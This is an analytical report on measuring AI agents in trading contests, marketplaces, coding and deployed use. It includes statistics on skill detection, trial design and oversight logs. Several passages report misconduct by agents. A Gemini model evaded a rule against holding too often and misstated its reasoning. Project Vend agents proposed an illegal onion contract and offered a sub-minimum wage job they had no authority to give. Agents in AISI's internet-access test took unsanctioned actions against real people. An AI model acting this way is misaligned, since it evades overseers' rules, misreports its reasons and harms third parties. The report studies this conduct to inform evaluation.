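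Simulation is less useful for trading. Replaying old prices to see what an agent would have earned can mislead, because the language model's training data may include what happened next. For example, a model asked in 2026 to trade as if it were March 2020 has been trained on text about the crash (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Tests of trading therefore have to use prices from after the model's training, which in practice usually means live markets.

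### Six models with $10,000 each

Nof1, an American start-up, ran the first season of its Alpha Arena contest for 17 days from 18 October 2025. It gave six language models $10,000 each to trade contracts on the prices of six cryptocurrencies. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received the same kind of market data and its own account balance every two or three minutes, but no news. It could then bet on a price rising or falling, hold its position or close it, without anyone's approval.

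The models could also use leverage of up to 20 times, so $1 in the account could control $20 of a coin. At that level, a 5% move in the wrong direction loses the whole dollar.

Reports of the final balances conflict. The first column below gives the balances Nof1's founder announced, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The second gives the balances implied by the percentage returns in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

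| Model | Founder's announcement | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,470 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,734 |

The two versions agree about the winners but not about the other models, and the balances for Gemini and Grok look almost swapped. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports a loss of more than 62% for GPT-5, which supports the later figure. In either version, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their money.

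A follow-up called Season 1.5 ran for two weeks in late 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology stocks in four parallel contests, starting each contest with $10,000 apiece. One contest imposed a defensive style, another encouraged high leverage, and a third let the models see how their rivals were doing. Six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of the initial $320,000. The winner, Grok 4.20, gained 12% on average and made money in all four contests, according to the founder's post in ForkLog. Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026, so the published results all come from models that their developers have since replaced.

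Overtrading is the best-supported explanation for some of the losses, because every trade incurs a fee whether or not it makes money. In early tests, trading costs dominated the results because the models took tiny gains that the fees cancelled out. In one Season 1.5 contest, Qwen made 1,418 trades, while Grok made 158 with the same instructions.

### How long skill takes to show

Suppose a trader's returns beat a safe investment by an average of μ a year, with a standard deviation of σ. The annual Sharpe ratio S is μ divided by σ, so it measures reward relative to risk. After T years, the standard error of the average annual return is σ/√T. The t-statistic, which compares the average with its standard error, is therefore about

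t = μ / (σ/√T) = S × √T

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 is the threshold for ruling out luck. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which many fund managers would envy, needs about four years to reach it. A contest of 17 days lasts 0.047 years, which gives

t = 1 × √0.047 ≈ 0.22

Skill is very hard to detect in a 17-day contest. Even this good trader would do worse than a safe investment in about 41% of such contests, and a trader would need a Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach a t-statistic of 2. The formula also assumes that extreme returns are rare, so it probably understates the uncertainty for highly leveraged accounts.

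The first season shows how easily an early lead can mislead. Around 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trades in the same coins with similar leverage and frequency, and found that about 10% of random traders did as well as the leader. The leader was the best of six, though, which makes the result even less impressive. If six random traders act independently, the chance that at least one does that well is

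1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

A week later the market had turned, and most of both models' gains had gone.

The contest also had no account that bought bitcoin and held it for comparison. Returns should be judged against the market, since losing 5% is good trading when prices fall by 20%. According to Sina, Nof1 plans to add comparisons of this kind.

More runs help if they are independent. With N independent contests of T years each, the t-statistic becomes S × √(NT), so a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about 86 contests of 17 days to reach 2. That is the same four years of trading in smaller pieces. It is tempting to save time by running 86 copies of the agent at once, but copies in the same market tend to win and lose together. If the correlation between any two accounts is r, then

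t = S × √( NT / (1 + (N − 1)r) )

The divisor is the same as for patients who share a clinic. With r at 0.5, 86 simultaneous accounts give about as much information as two independent ones, and t is 0.30. Adding thousands more accounts would hardly change either figure.

The results of different models are not independent either. In Alpha Arena, the models saw the same prices, followed the same instructions and traded coins that tend to rise and fall together. Models with similar training may also detect the same patterns. If several large accounts trade on one pattern at once, they worsen each other's prices, though accounts of $10,000 are too small for this to matter much.

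Grok's four profits in four contests are weaker evidence of skill than they appear, because the contests all covered the same two weeks and the same stocks. A model that happened to favour the right stocks in one contest would probably have done so in the others, so Grok may have been lucky only once. If the six profitable results had been spread at random among the 32 accounts, the chance that some model would profit in all four of its contests would be only about 1 in 300, but that calculation ignores the connection between a model's results.

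A shared market is an advantage when the aim is to rank the models, because the movements common to both accounts cancel out. For two equally volatile accounts, the t-statistic for the difference is

(S₁ − S₂) × √T / √(2(1 − r))

If two accounts' returns have a correlation (r) of 0.9 and their Sharpe ratios differ by 1, the expected t-statistic for the difference is 0.48 after 17 days. That is more than twice the 0.22 for judging one account alone, but still far too low to show which account is better. Unsurprisingly, rankings change between contests. DeepSeek came second in the first season of Alpha Arena but lost 15.1% in a live currency-trading experiment in which Qwen gained 9.9% (HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*).

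Results across many contests are more informative than any one winner. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such arenas, and ThinkAdvisor reports that at least one model made a profit in every arena, while the median model made money in only two. Models that had no edge and paid fees would produce roughly these results. Public contests may still miss successful agents, because anyone with a profitable trading system has good reason to keep it secret.

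### Strong and weak negotiators assigned by chance

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) randomly assigned people stronger or weaker agents. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they would like to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised the goods, haggled and agreed prices over Slack without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

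| Outcome | Effect of having Opus rather than Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

These effects are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

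Project Deal could detect a difference with only 69 people because, as in a crossover trial, each person brought the same goods and instructions to every version of the market. The price results are weaker evidence than the number of deals because they cover only items that sold, and which items sold wasn't random.

People exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, so the randomized comparison measures what the agents agreed to, not what anyone received. Participants didn't know which market was real until they had completed the survey.

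Interference also limits what the price effects mean. The buyer pays the seller's extra $2.68, so if everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, the gains to sellers and buyers would nearly cancel. The extra deals might disappear too, because Opus users may have made deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. The real market, in which everyone had Opus, produced 186 of the four markets' 782 deals, while the other three averaged 199. One market is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that stronger agents increase trade overall.

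Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Average fairness ratings support this, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. The rankings are less conclusive. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the results from Opus (61%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 76%), so a clear majority might well have noticed a difference. Satisfaction would still have been a poor substitute for counting deals and prices.

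### Profits that should worry the owner

On 19 October 2025, Claude took a bitcoin position of about $67,000 in the Alpha Arena contest, with an account worth $10,259. The price rose by 2.75% overnight, and the position closed automatically with a gain of roughly $1,840, or 18% of the account. But a fall of less than 4% would have made the exchange forcibly close the position. Claude had set an automatic sale to limit its loss to about $1,000, which still put a tenth of the account at risk on one trade. By the end of the contest, the account had lost at least 31% of its original value.

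Some risks stay hidden for much longer. An agent that gains 2% in 29 months out of 30, on average, and loses everything in the other would lose money in the long run. But it would make a profit in 97% of one-month trials, and about two thirds of such agents would get through a whole year without a loss. Trial reports should therefore include leverage and the largest possible loss as well as the profit.

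A profit can also come from breaking the law. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance. The chief executive agent welcomed the idea and suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other any difference from the market price. If onions had fallen to $0.50, the shop would have made $60, which would have looked like any other income. A 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions. The agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the law.

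The shopkeeping agent also offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to act as a security guard, although it had no authority to hire anyone. If the employee had accepted, the low wage would have made the shop look more efficient.

Agents can also get around rules set by the people running a trial. In a test before Alpha Arena began, Nof1 barred a Gemini model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model issued a new trading plan to get around the limit, then went back to holding. The reason it gave for the plan differed from the one in its internal reasoning. An account balance would show none of this, and training agents on profit alone could reward such behaviour.

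A trial can subtract the cost of each violation from the agent's profit, but this can make cheating look acceptable. Suppose one agent earns $1,000 honestly, and another earns $1,300 while refusing $200 of refunds that it owes. After the deduction, the second agent is still $100 ahead. It is better to report violations separately from profit, by type and severity, and to reject any agent that commits serious ones, however much it earns.

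The number of violations recorded depends on how many opportunities the agent had to commit them and how carefully someone looked. Anthropic's staff spent months trying to trick the shopkeeper, so its record isn't comparable with that of an agent in a quiet shop. Giving every agent the same set of improper requests would make the comparison fairer. The report should also include violations that people prevented. The agents would have gone ahead with the onion contract without the employee's warning, but a list of completed violations would leave it out because nobody signed it.

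## Coding agents, from passed tests to software in use

Code goes through several stages before anyone can use it, and coding agents look far more productive at the early stages than the late ones.

### How far an agent may go alone

A software project keeps its code in a repository. To change the code, a developer submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues can inspect. If they approve it, someone merges it into the main version. From time to time, developers package the main version as a release for users.

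A coding agent can usually do everything up to the merge. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes an agent that GitHub, the dominant code-hosting site, launched in May 2025. After a developer assigns it a task, the agent finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and opens a draft pull request. The developer then merges the draft or asks for revisions. None of the autonomous agents in the study could issue a release.

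By 2026, human approval had become a weaker check in some places. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

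*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so it seems to come from a few prolific people. In repositories that stayed active throughout, people reviewed only about 40% of the pull requests from "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. But the rate for this group was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-made pull requests, so much of the shortfall in review predates the agents.

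### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

The table lists five outcomes of an agent's edit, from the nearest to the furthest.

| Outcome | When it is known | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The change passes its tests | Minutes | Faults the tests don't cover |
| Maintainers accept it | Hours or days | Faults the reviewers overlook |
| Nobody has to undo or repair it | Weeks or months | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |
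| The project releases it | Weeks or months | Whether anyone wants it |
| People use it | Months | Whether it does them any good |

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the first two. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with automated tests to grade solutions. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, judged 296 changes written by five language models. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

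METR's figures imply that the maintainers would have merged about 37% of the 265 AI-written changes that had passed the tests. They would have merged only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The AI rate is about 55% of the human rate, which is why METR's summary says that roughly half of the test-passing changes would not be merged. With only 47 changes, the human rate has a 95% interval of 54% to 80%, and that uncertainty alone means the relative rate could be anywhere from 47% to 69%.

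METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style, which doesn't immediately harm users, to not fixing the problem. Still, an agent allowed to merge whatever passed the tests would have merged all 265 changes. An agent may also write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

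Merge speed is a poor proxy for whether pull requests are accepted. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that projects merged agents' pull requests faster, on average, than human ones, possibly because developers gave the agents narrower tasks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Both results could be right, since only the second comparison adjusts for the size of the change.

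### Merged changes that go wrong later

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

The company didn't assign the AI tools at random, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a gain of about 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. When they treated adoption as a single step, they got 42% with their basic method but only 14% and 18% with two stricter ones, and neither of the lower estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level.

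Developers revert a merged change by undoing it with another pull request. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as output grew, which is encouraging because lighter review could easily have let more bad code through. But the number of reverts still rose. At the April 2026 level of use, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. A team that previously made 1,000 pull requests, including 40 reverts, would now make 1,800, including 56 reverts. Its revert rate would fall from 4% to 3.1%, but it would undo 40% more changes, and that increase may matter more to users than the rate.

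Bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The developers may have been repairing old faults they previously had no time for, or new faults in AI-written code. He and colleagues had no issue-tracker records to separate the two. They found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is evidence against a large increase in obvious bugs, but two weeks is too short to detect faults that take months to appear.

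### Releases and downloads

Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a non-adopter who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year to avoid comparing adopters with people whose AI use was undetected. The table shows the average effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of edits. Supervised agents work while the developer watches. The last column counts only what autonomous agents produced themselves.

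| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not applicable |

The paper's main result is that AI raised coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30%. These figures are sums along the rows for commits and releases, and they combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025. The researchers therefore didn't observe the whole 180% gain in any one group of developers.

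The commit and release figures also come from different sets of developers. The researchers could measure a percentage change in releases only for developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, which was 7,335 of the 57,377 adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent. Those developers were probably more active to begin with, and AI helps active developers less. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. Part of the drop between commits and releases may therefore come from measuring different developers rather than different stages of work. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the researchers found the same pattern across levels of earlier activity.

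Developers may also adopt a tool just as a busy period begins. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis for Docker, a packaging tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if that whole rise is bias, most of the 109% gain from supervised agents remains. A similar bias could account for the 20% gain in releases, although the researchers report much smaller effects for the non-AI tools at every stage.

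Evidence about use comes from app stores and has no control group. Before agents spread, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued an earlier decline.

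The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps aren't giving people better matches to their tastes, but that goes too far, because the number of apps with at least ten ratings can grow even as their share falls. If the number of new apps doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while that share fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 10,500 to 14,000. The flat totals are better evidence that the extra software has found few users so far.

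### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues think the main cause is that people still do the later stages. In their model, AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while human effort at the next stage stays the same. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

G = [0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is how strongly each stage depends on the one before it, and the exponents reflect how badly extra code substitutes for human effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the model predicts that files would rise by a factor of

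[0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54

or 54%. Repeating the calculation gives 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for repositories and 9% for releases, which is fairly close to the measured effects. Under these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents can do better because they also help with the later stages.

The good fit doesn't prove that human effort is the bottleneck, because the researchers chose two values to match five results, and anything that made the gains shrink steadily would fit about as well. The software company's records are more direct evidence. Its pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but its pool of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. However, the company merged the extra work by reviewing it less. Lower standards can remove a bottleneck, but the resulting problems may only appear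 later.

Gains could also shrink because the extra work is worth less. A team tends to build its most useful features first, so when coding takes less effort, it builds ones it had reasonably put off. In the app stores, the new apps may be worse, or good ones may be competing for a fixed amount of attention. The available data can't separate these explanations or rule out a delay, since releases rose gradually after adoption and the researchers counted only three months of use for each app.

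The data suggest that developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. At the company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and on GitHub the average commit didn't shrink. Wordier code could explain part of the large rise in lines, but not the rise in releases.

An experiment could test the bottleneck explanation by giving extra reviewer hours to randomly chosen repositories. If those repositories released more, review was holding them back. If they didn't, the extra changes were probably not worth releasing, or some other stage was the limit.

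### Who did the work

An agent's contribution is hard to measure when a person shared the work. The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and by April 2026 about 90% of pull requests had the label. He and colleagues couldn't observe how anyone decided to attach it. On GitHub, developers often commit an agent's work under their own names. A label also doesn't show whether the person rewrote half the code or approved it unread.

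Demirer and colleagues credit autonomous agents with the commits those agents made, and supervised agents with the rise in commits under human names. If a developer gave four tasks to an autonomous agent and spent the free afternoon writing code by hand, they would credit the afternoon's work to supervised agents, although the autonomous agent made it possible.

Better labels would not fully solve this. Suppose that out of ten tasks, a developer alone would complete six well, an agent alone five, and the two together nine. Adding the agent to the developer gains three tasks, but adding the developer to the agent gains four, which would credit the agent with the other five. The agent has no single true share, because the right comparison depends on the decision being made. A company deciding whether to buy the agent should compare nine with six, while one deciding whether to let it merge changes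 alone should compare nine with five.

The share of code that AI writes can therefore be much larger than the gain in output. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) uses a program trained to recognise AI-written code. It estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions (short, reusable blocks of code) that American programmers produce, but that this raised output by only 3.6%. Programmers would presumably have written most of those functions themselves.

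Because of this dilution, trials need more people to detect effects on distant outcomes such as releases. Supervised agents raised commits about 5.4 times as much as they raised releases. If the two measures varied equally between developers, a trial would need about 29 (5.4²) times as many people to detect the effect on releases as to detect the effect on commits.

### Randomising what the agent may do

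METR's comparison, the study of one company and the GitHub analysis were not randomised trials. METR's comes closest to an experiment, because maintainers judged code changes for the same set of problems without knowing who wrote them. The other two studies depend on adjusting for differences between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't.

Randomised trials exist, but they measure earlier outcomes than software in use, such as task time and completed pull requests. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews several. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on only some of the tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. The trial used tools from early 2025, so its result may not hold for current agents. In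 field experiments, developers offered an AI coding assistant completed 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture, though these estimates are imprecise.

All of these trials randomised access to a tool, and a person still decided what to do with its work. A trial of an agent's authority would instead follow the design of the meal-entry trial in insulin pump users. It would assign every task to the same agent, with the same model and instructions, and randomise how much the agent could do without approval.

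| Group | Before the merge | After the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | A person reads and approves the change | A person decides when to release it |
| Review later | The change must pass tests and an AI review | A person reads it within two days and decides when to release it |
| Agent releases | The change must pass tests and an AI review | The agent releases it to 1% of users, and software reverses it if errors rise |

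Engineers would decide which tasks were eligible before tasks were randomly assigned to groups, excluding payments, security and anything they couldn't reverse. The main outcome could be whether anyone had to revert or urgently repair the change within 60 days of its release. The trial should also track tasks the agent abandoned, reviewers' hours and how many people used each feature. Engineers who didn't know which group a change belonged to would investigate the faults. They would also inspect a random sample of changes from every group after 60 days, since a group with less review might otherwise appear safer only because fewer people had looked for faults.

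Suppose that 2% of changes need such a repair when a person approves them first. To show that reviewing later adds no more than 1 percentage point, with an 80% chance of success if the true rates are equal, the trial would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 3,070

changes in each of those two groups. The company in the study averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could have run this comparison in a few months even if most tasks were ineligible. Serious incidents would be much harder to study. If they follow one change in 1,000 and the margin is half that rate, each group needs about 63,000 changes.

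Assigning individual tasks also creates interference, since a faulty change in one group can break another group's code. Assigning whole repositories reduces this problem but, as with whole clinics, requires a larger trial. With 364 repositories, as at the company, and a correlation of 0.02 between changes in the same repository, the first comparison would need about 9,100 changes in total instead of 6,140. It would need more if a few repositories accounted for most of the changes. Reviewers should also work in only one group, so that time saved in one group doesn't improve another's results.

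It is unclear whether anyone has run such a trial. The software trials in Lobentanzer's review all randomised access to a tool rather than the tool's level of authority, though a company may have tested different levels privately. When the company in the study began approving changes automatically, it could have started with a random half of its repositories and used the rest as a control group, at little extra cost.

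## What records of deployed agents show

Without trials that randomise an agent's authority, most evidence about agents in ordinary use comes from their operators' records. These can cover millions of actions, far more than any trial. They mostly describe what the agent did and how its user reacted, and usually leave out later effects on other people.

### What an operator can record

| Record | What it contains | What it can miss |
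|---|---|---|
| Actions | Every command, web request or message from the agent | Effects outside the operator's own systems |
| Permissions | Which actions the user approved, singly or in advance | Whether the user read the request |
| Interruptions | When the user stopped the agent partway | Errors the user didn't notice |
| Escalations | When the agent stopped to ask | Times when it should have asked |
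| Reversals | Changes that somebody undid | Mistakes that nobody noticed or could undo |
| Complaints | Harm that somebody linked to the agent | Harm to people who don't know an agent was involved |
| Incidents | Events that staff investigated | Events that staff never saw or thought too minor |

Effects on third parties are the hardest to see in an agent's logs. If an agent posts a false review of a restaurant, the log records one posted message, and the lost business appears only in the restaurant's accounts. Logs are also likely to miss delayed harm, since a wrong entry in a tax return may cause trouble a year after the session ends. Even the user's success is uncertain, because a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

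Some gaps in these records depend on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that two of the 30 agents it covers, both of which browse the web, give users no way to step in once the agent has started. Their logs would contain no interruptions however badly they worked. Permission records can miss a different problem, because an agent can respect every permission boundary and still go beyond the task it was given, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

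### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but it can't reliably link the customers' tool calls into sessions, so it had to judge each call on its own.

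For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying conversations. A Claude model classified the actions and grouped similar ones, and the software dropped any group with too few actions or customers. This is a sensible way to study private data, but it removes rare uses, which may well include the most dangerous ones.

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn in Claude Code took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the study. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Turn length is a weak measure of authority, though, because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn.

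Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

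That explanation is plausible, but the change in approval habits probably doesn't account for all the extra interruptions. For that change alone to raise the interruption rate from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns with automatic approval off and 21% with it on. Such a large gap seems unlikely. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks.

Part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect which users kept using the agent. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been more willing than others to trust the agent from the start.

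Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is a share of actions rather than jobs, so at that rate an agent that takes 100 actions to finish a job would take 0.8 irreversible ones on average. Reading a file counts as much as sending an email, and sampling single actions gives the most weight to long coding sessions.

Anthropic also estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions. The true share is probably lower, because Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a person when they did not. The estimate was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, so people seem to be less involved when mistakes are harder to spot.

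The study has other limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. The data come from one developer's models over a few months, and the only complete sessions come from a product used overwhelmingly for programming. Customers may review an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the actions may not have been real, since Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests.

### Independent logs of coding sessions

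For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had chosen to log their sessions publicly, so they are probably more enthusiastic than most. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
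| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | Almost an hour |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% to 9%, depending on experience | 4.5% |
| Agent's questions to the user | More frequent than interruptions | Less frequent than interruptions (about 3% of turns) |

The last row matters most for agents that act within set limits, because an agent that asks when it is unsure needs less supervision. Anthropic presents its agent's questions as an important kind of oversight, but agents in the independent data rarely asked any. Differences in users, dates or the definition of a question might explain the disagreement. Different products can't easily explain it, because most of the independent data also came from Claude Code.

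Interruptions also make up a small share of users' objections. The developers interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, often by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. An operator who counted only interruptions would have missed about nine in ten objections.

Baumann and colleagues had an AI model rate each session out of 100 to try to measure whether users got what they wanted. The average was 73.2. But people may be less likely to leave a record of work they abandoned. If missing sessions made up 20% of the total and each would have scored zero, the overall average would be 58.6.

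A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, so the study can describe users in general but provides little evidence about how one person's habits change.

### What fewer interruptions may mean

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which suggests that it needed less correction. However, Claude judged both the difficulty and the success of each task. Staff may also have intervened less because they trusted the agent more or watched it less closely.

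In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 80 minor and 20 serious errors in 1,000 turns, and users interrupt it for 60% of the errors of each kind. The number of interruptions later halves. The table lists three possible reasons.

| | Minor and serious errors | Interruptions | Serious errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 and 20 | 60 | 8 |
| Better work: half as many errors | 40 and 10 | 30 | 4 |
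| More trust: users overlook most minor errors | 80 and 20 | 30 | 8 |
| Less attention: users catch half as many errors | 80 and 20 | 30 | 14 |

The operator's log would contain 30 interruptions in each of the later cases, whether the number of serious errors that got through had halved, stayed the same or risen by three quarters.

Users may not be paying attention. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Asking users whether they still pay attention may not help much, because *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people using interviews and observations of everyday use, found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

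Measuring the quality of accepted work is more informative. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote more than 99% of the code they saved, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. The sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything also introduced about 3.2 times as many security flaws per saved line, which suggests that developers kept more lines because they checked them less, rather than because the code was better. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an automated scanner counted the flaws and developers may hand over whole projects when security matters less.

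*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that operators could test users' attention directly by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether users catch them. In the invented example, 100 planted errors would distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 30%, since the margin of error on each is about 10 percentage points. Comparing the catch rates for minor and serious errors would also show whether users had become selective or merely careless. The planted errors must be harmless, easy to remove and about as hard to spot as real ones.

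An operator could also have experts inspect a random sample of turns that nobody interrupted and count the errors that users missed. Comparing the counts over time would show whether the agent had improved.

Accident reports are a poor substitute for such samples. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of agents harming files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them, or 28%. In Anthropic's data, between 20% and just over 40% of sessions used automatic approval, so a 28% share of accidents is about what one would expect if the setting made no difference. The comparison can't establish that automatic approval adds no risk, however, because the two datasets cover different people and products and some reports may not mention the setting.

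### The 122 runs with live internet access

Ordinary usage logs contain few confirmed cases of an agent seriously exceeding its authority, so much of the evidence comes from tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gave seven models the same cybersecurity challenge with open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations across 10 of the 122 runs. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

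The rate per run is

10 / 122 = 8.2%

with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14.4%, using the same method (Wilson's) as for Nolla's agreement test. Dividing 19 by 122 would be wrong, because the 19 actions were not separate events. Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% (11.4 to 35.2) |
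| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% (0.5 to 14.5) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0 to 8.0) |

The overall rate depends on how often AISI happened to run each model, so the rates for single models are more useful. All the intervals are probably too narrow because they assume independent runs. One agent left material online that agents in later runs found and used, which is another case of interference. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 61 independent ones, the interval for the overall rate would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

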